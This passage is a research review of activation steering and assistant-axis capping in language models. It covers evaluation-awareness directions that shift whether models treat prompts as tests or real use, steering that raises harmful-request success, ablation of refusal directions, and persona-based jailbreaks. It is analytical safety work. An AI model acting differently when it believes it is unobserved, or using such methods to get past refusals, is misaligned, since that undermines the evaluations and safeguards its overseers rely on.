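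Steering at a single layer barely affected behaviour. In three models, it changed the AUROC for telling evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts by at most 0.017. Steering three layers of Llama 3.1 8B had much larger effects, which random vectors did not reproduce. The model's AUROC on the same task fell by up to 0.123, and the success rate of harmful requests moved by 7.5 percentage points in either direction. On a third task, the model labelled every deployment prompt as an evaluation.

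Nayan and colleagues conclude that control requires steering several layers. But they tested single-layer and three-layer steering on different models, so Llama might simply be easier to steer. Applying both to the same model would settle this.

It is also doubtful that the direction represents "I am being tested". Steering Llama towards evaluation made harmful requests succeed more often. In a separate test of 35 models, telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If the direction represented being graded, steering towards it should have made Llama more careful. The results fit better with a direction that represents artificial situations.

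Two months later, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that steering one layer could change how openly a model mentioned being tested. They computed the steering direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, this direction separated real conversations from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. But the models rarely mentioned being tested, and a prompt's projection onto the direction barely predicted whether they would.

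They then steered four of the models and had GPT-5.4 rate how openly the replies showed awareness of a test, from 0 to 3. The average rating rose by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effects were irregular, and some settings produced empty replies.

These results are compatible with those of Nayan and colleagues because the two groups measured different behaviours. Adding a vector built from the words "AI evaluator" may make a model talk about evaluators without changing how it handles a harmful request. The largest steering vectors added were as large as an average activation. The test provides little evidence about whether steering can make a model act as if it were in ordinary use, because the ratings without steering were already close to zero.

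The effect of steering can also reverse during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction to Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered a yes/no question, then steered the model along that direction. In an empty conversation, this biased the model towards "yes", as intended. After the conversation about chakras, the same steering biased its answers to questions about chakras towards "no". In the conversation about consciousness, steering worked as intended both times, so a method that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

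This could be a problem for capping, which uses a fixed axis computed from answers to isolated questions. The replayed conversations suggest that the Assistant Axis can keep its effect over many turns, but there were only a few such conversations. A more thorough test would apply the cap at different points in many conversations and measure the change in the next reply.

Steering some modes may also require more than one direction. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that a single direction could reliably induce and suppress safety refusals, but that even five together were not enough for refusals in general contexts. Joad and colleagues similarly found that models still decline many unclear or impossible requests after the safety direction is ablated. A cap that works for one kind of refusal may therefore not work for others.

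### The cost to fiction, role-play and support

Even if a cap works as designed, it may interfere with things users want. Emotional confessions and requests for a literary voice also move models away from the assistant end, and the cap limits that movement whether or not the conversation is harmful.

Fiction may be especially vulnerable because it seems to share features with role-play in Gemma 3 4B. When Danilov and colleagues steered with such features, activations moved along the axis between the assistant and its characters by more than the features' overlap with that axis would explain. If larger models work similarly, a floor meant to stop a harmful persona could also make a ghost story sound like a professional report. Capped Qwen still played the broker, but a broker gives advice, so that role is probably easier for a capped model than a ghost.

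Emotional support is a harder case because the conversations that most need a safeguard resemble ones that users value. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use Character.AI, describes "comfort bots" and characters as specific as a therapist for moving house. These characters mainly offered reassurance and did not challenge beliefs. A cap would change the characters before anyone knows whether this approach helps users or delays the help they need.

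The kind of character also matters. In *Beyond Her* (2026), mentors and supportive friends were associated with better short-term mood in every group of users, while antagonists were associated with the lowest mood scores. Results for romantic companions varied between groups. Participants' preferences for certain characters may explain part of this, so the study doesn't establish that the roles caused the moods. Still, a supportive friend and a possessive lover might be equally far from the assistant, and a cap based on distance alone would treat them the same.

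The four benchmarks would probably not detect such losses. IFEval tests whether a reply follows explicit instructions, and the knowledge and maths tests have correct answers. EQ-Bench comes closest, and Lu and colleagues included it because they suspected capping might weaken "soft skills". But it has only 171 problems, in which a model rates the feelings of characters in a written dialogue. A model could do this well and still respond coldly to a user. None of the four measures the quality of a story, whether a character stays convincing, or how a user feels after ten turns. The researchers also chose the settings by adding up the changes across benchmarks, so a gain in one could offset a loss in another.

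*CompanionBench* (2026) is closer to what such a test would need. It scores emotional companionship turn by turn, including how well the model recognises feelings and maintains continuity with earlier turns. In a crisis, the criteria change to reward the model for staying with the user and directing them to help, but not for disputing their distorted thoughts. Running the benchmark with and without the cap would show whether capping makes models safer in a crisis but less warm in ordinary conversation. Fiction and role-play would need a similar comparison, with readers judging pairs of replies without knowing which came from the capped model.

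An operator could also let the intended mode change during a conversation. Before each reply, *PERSONA* (2026) predicts how much to adjust each of five personality traits, and it skips small adjustments. A cap could similarly use a lower floor after a user asks for a story. But persona-based jailbreaks are also requests to play a character, so the system would have to distinguish a villain in a story from a persona that gives the user real instructions for causing harm.
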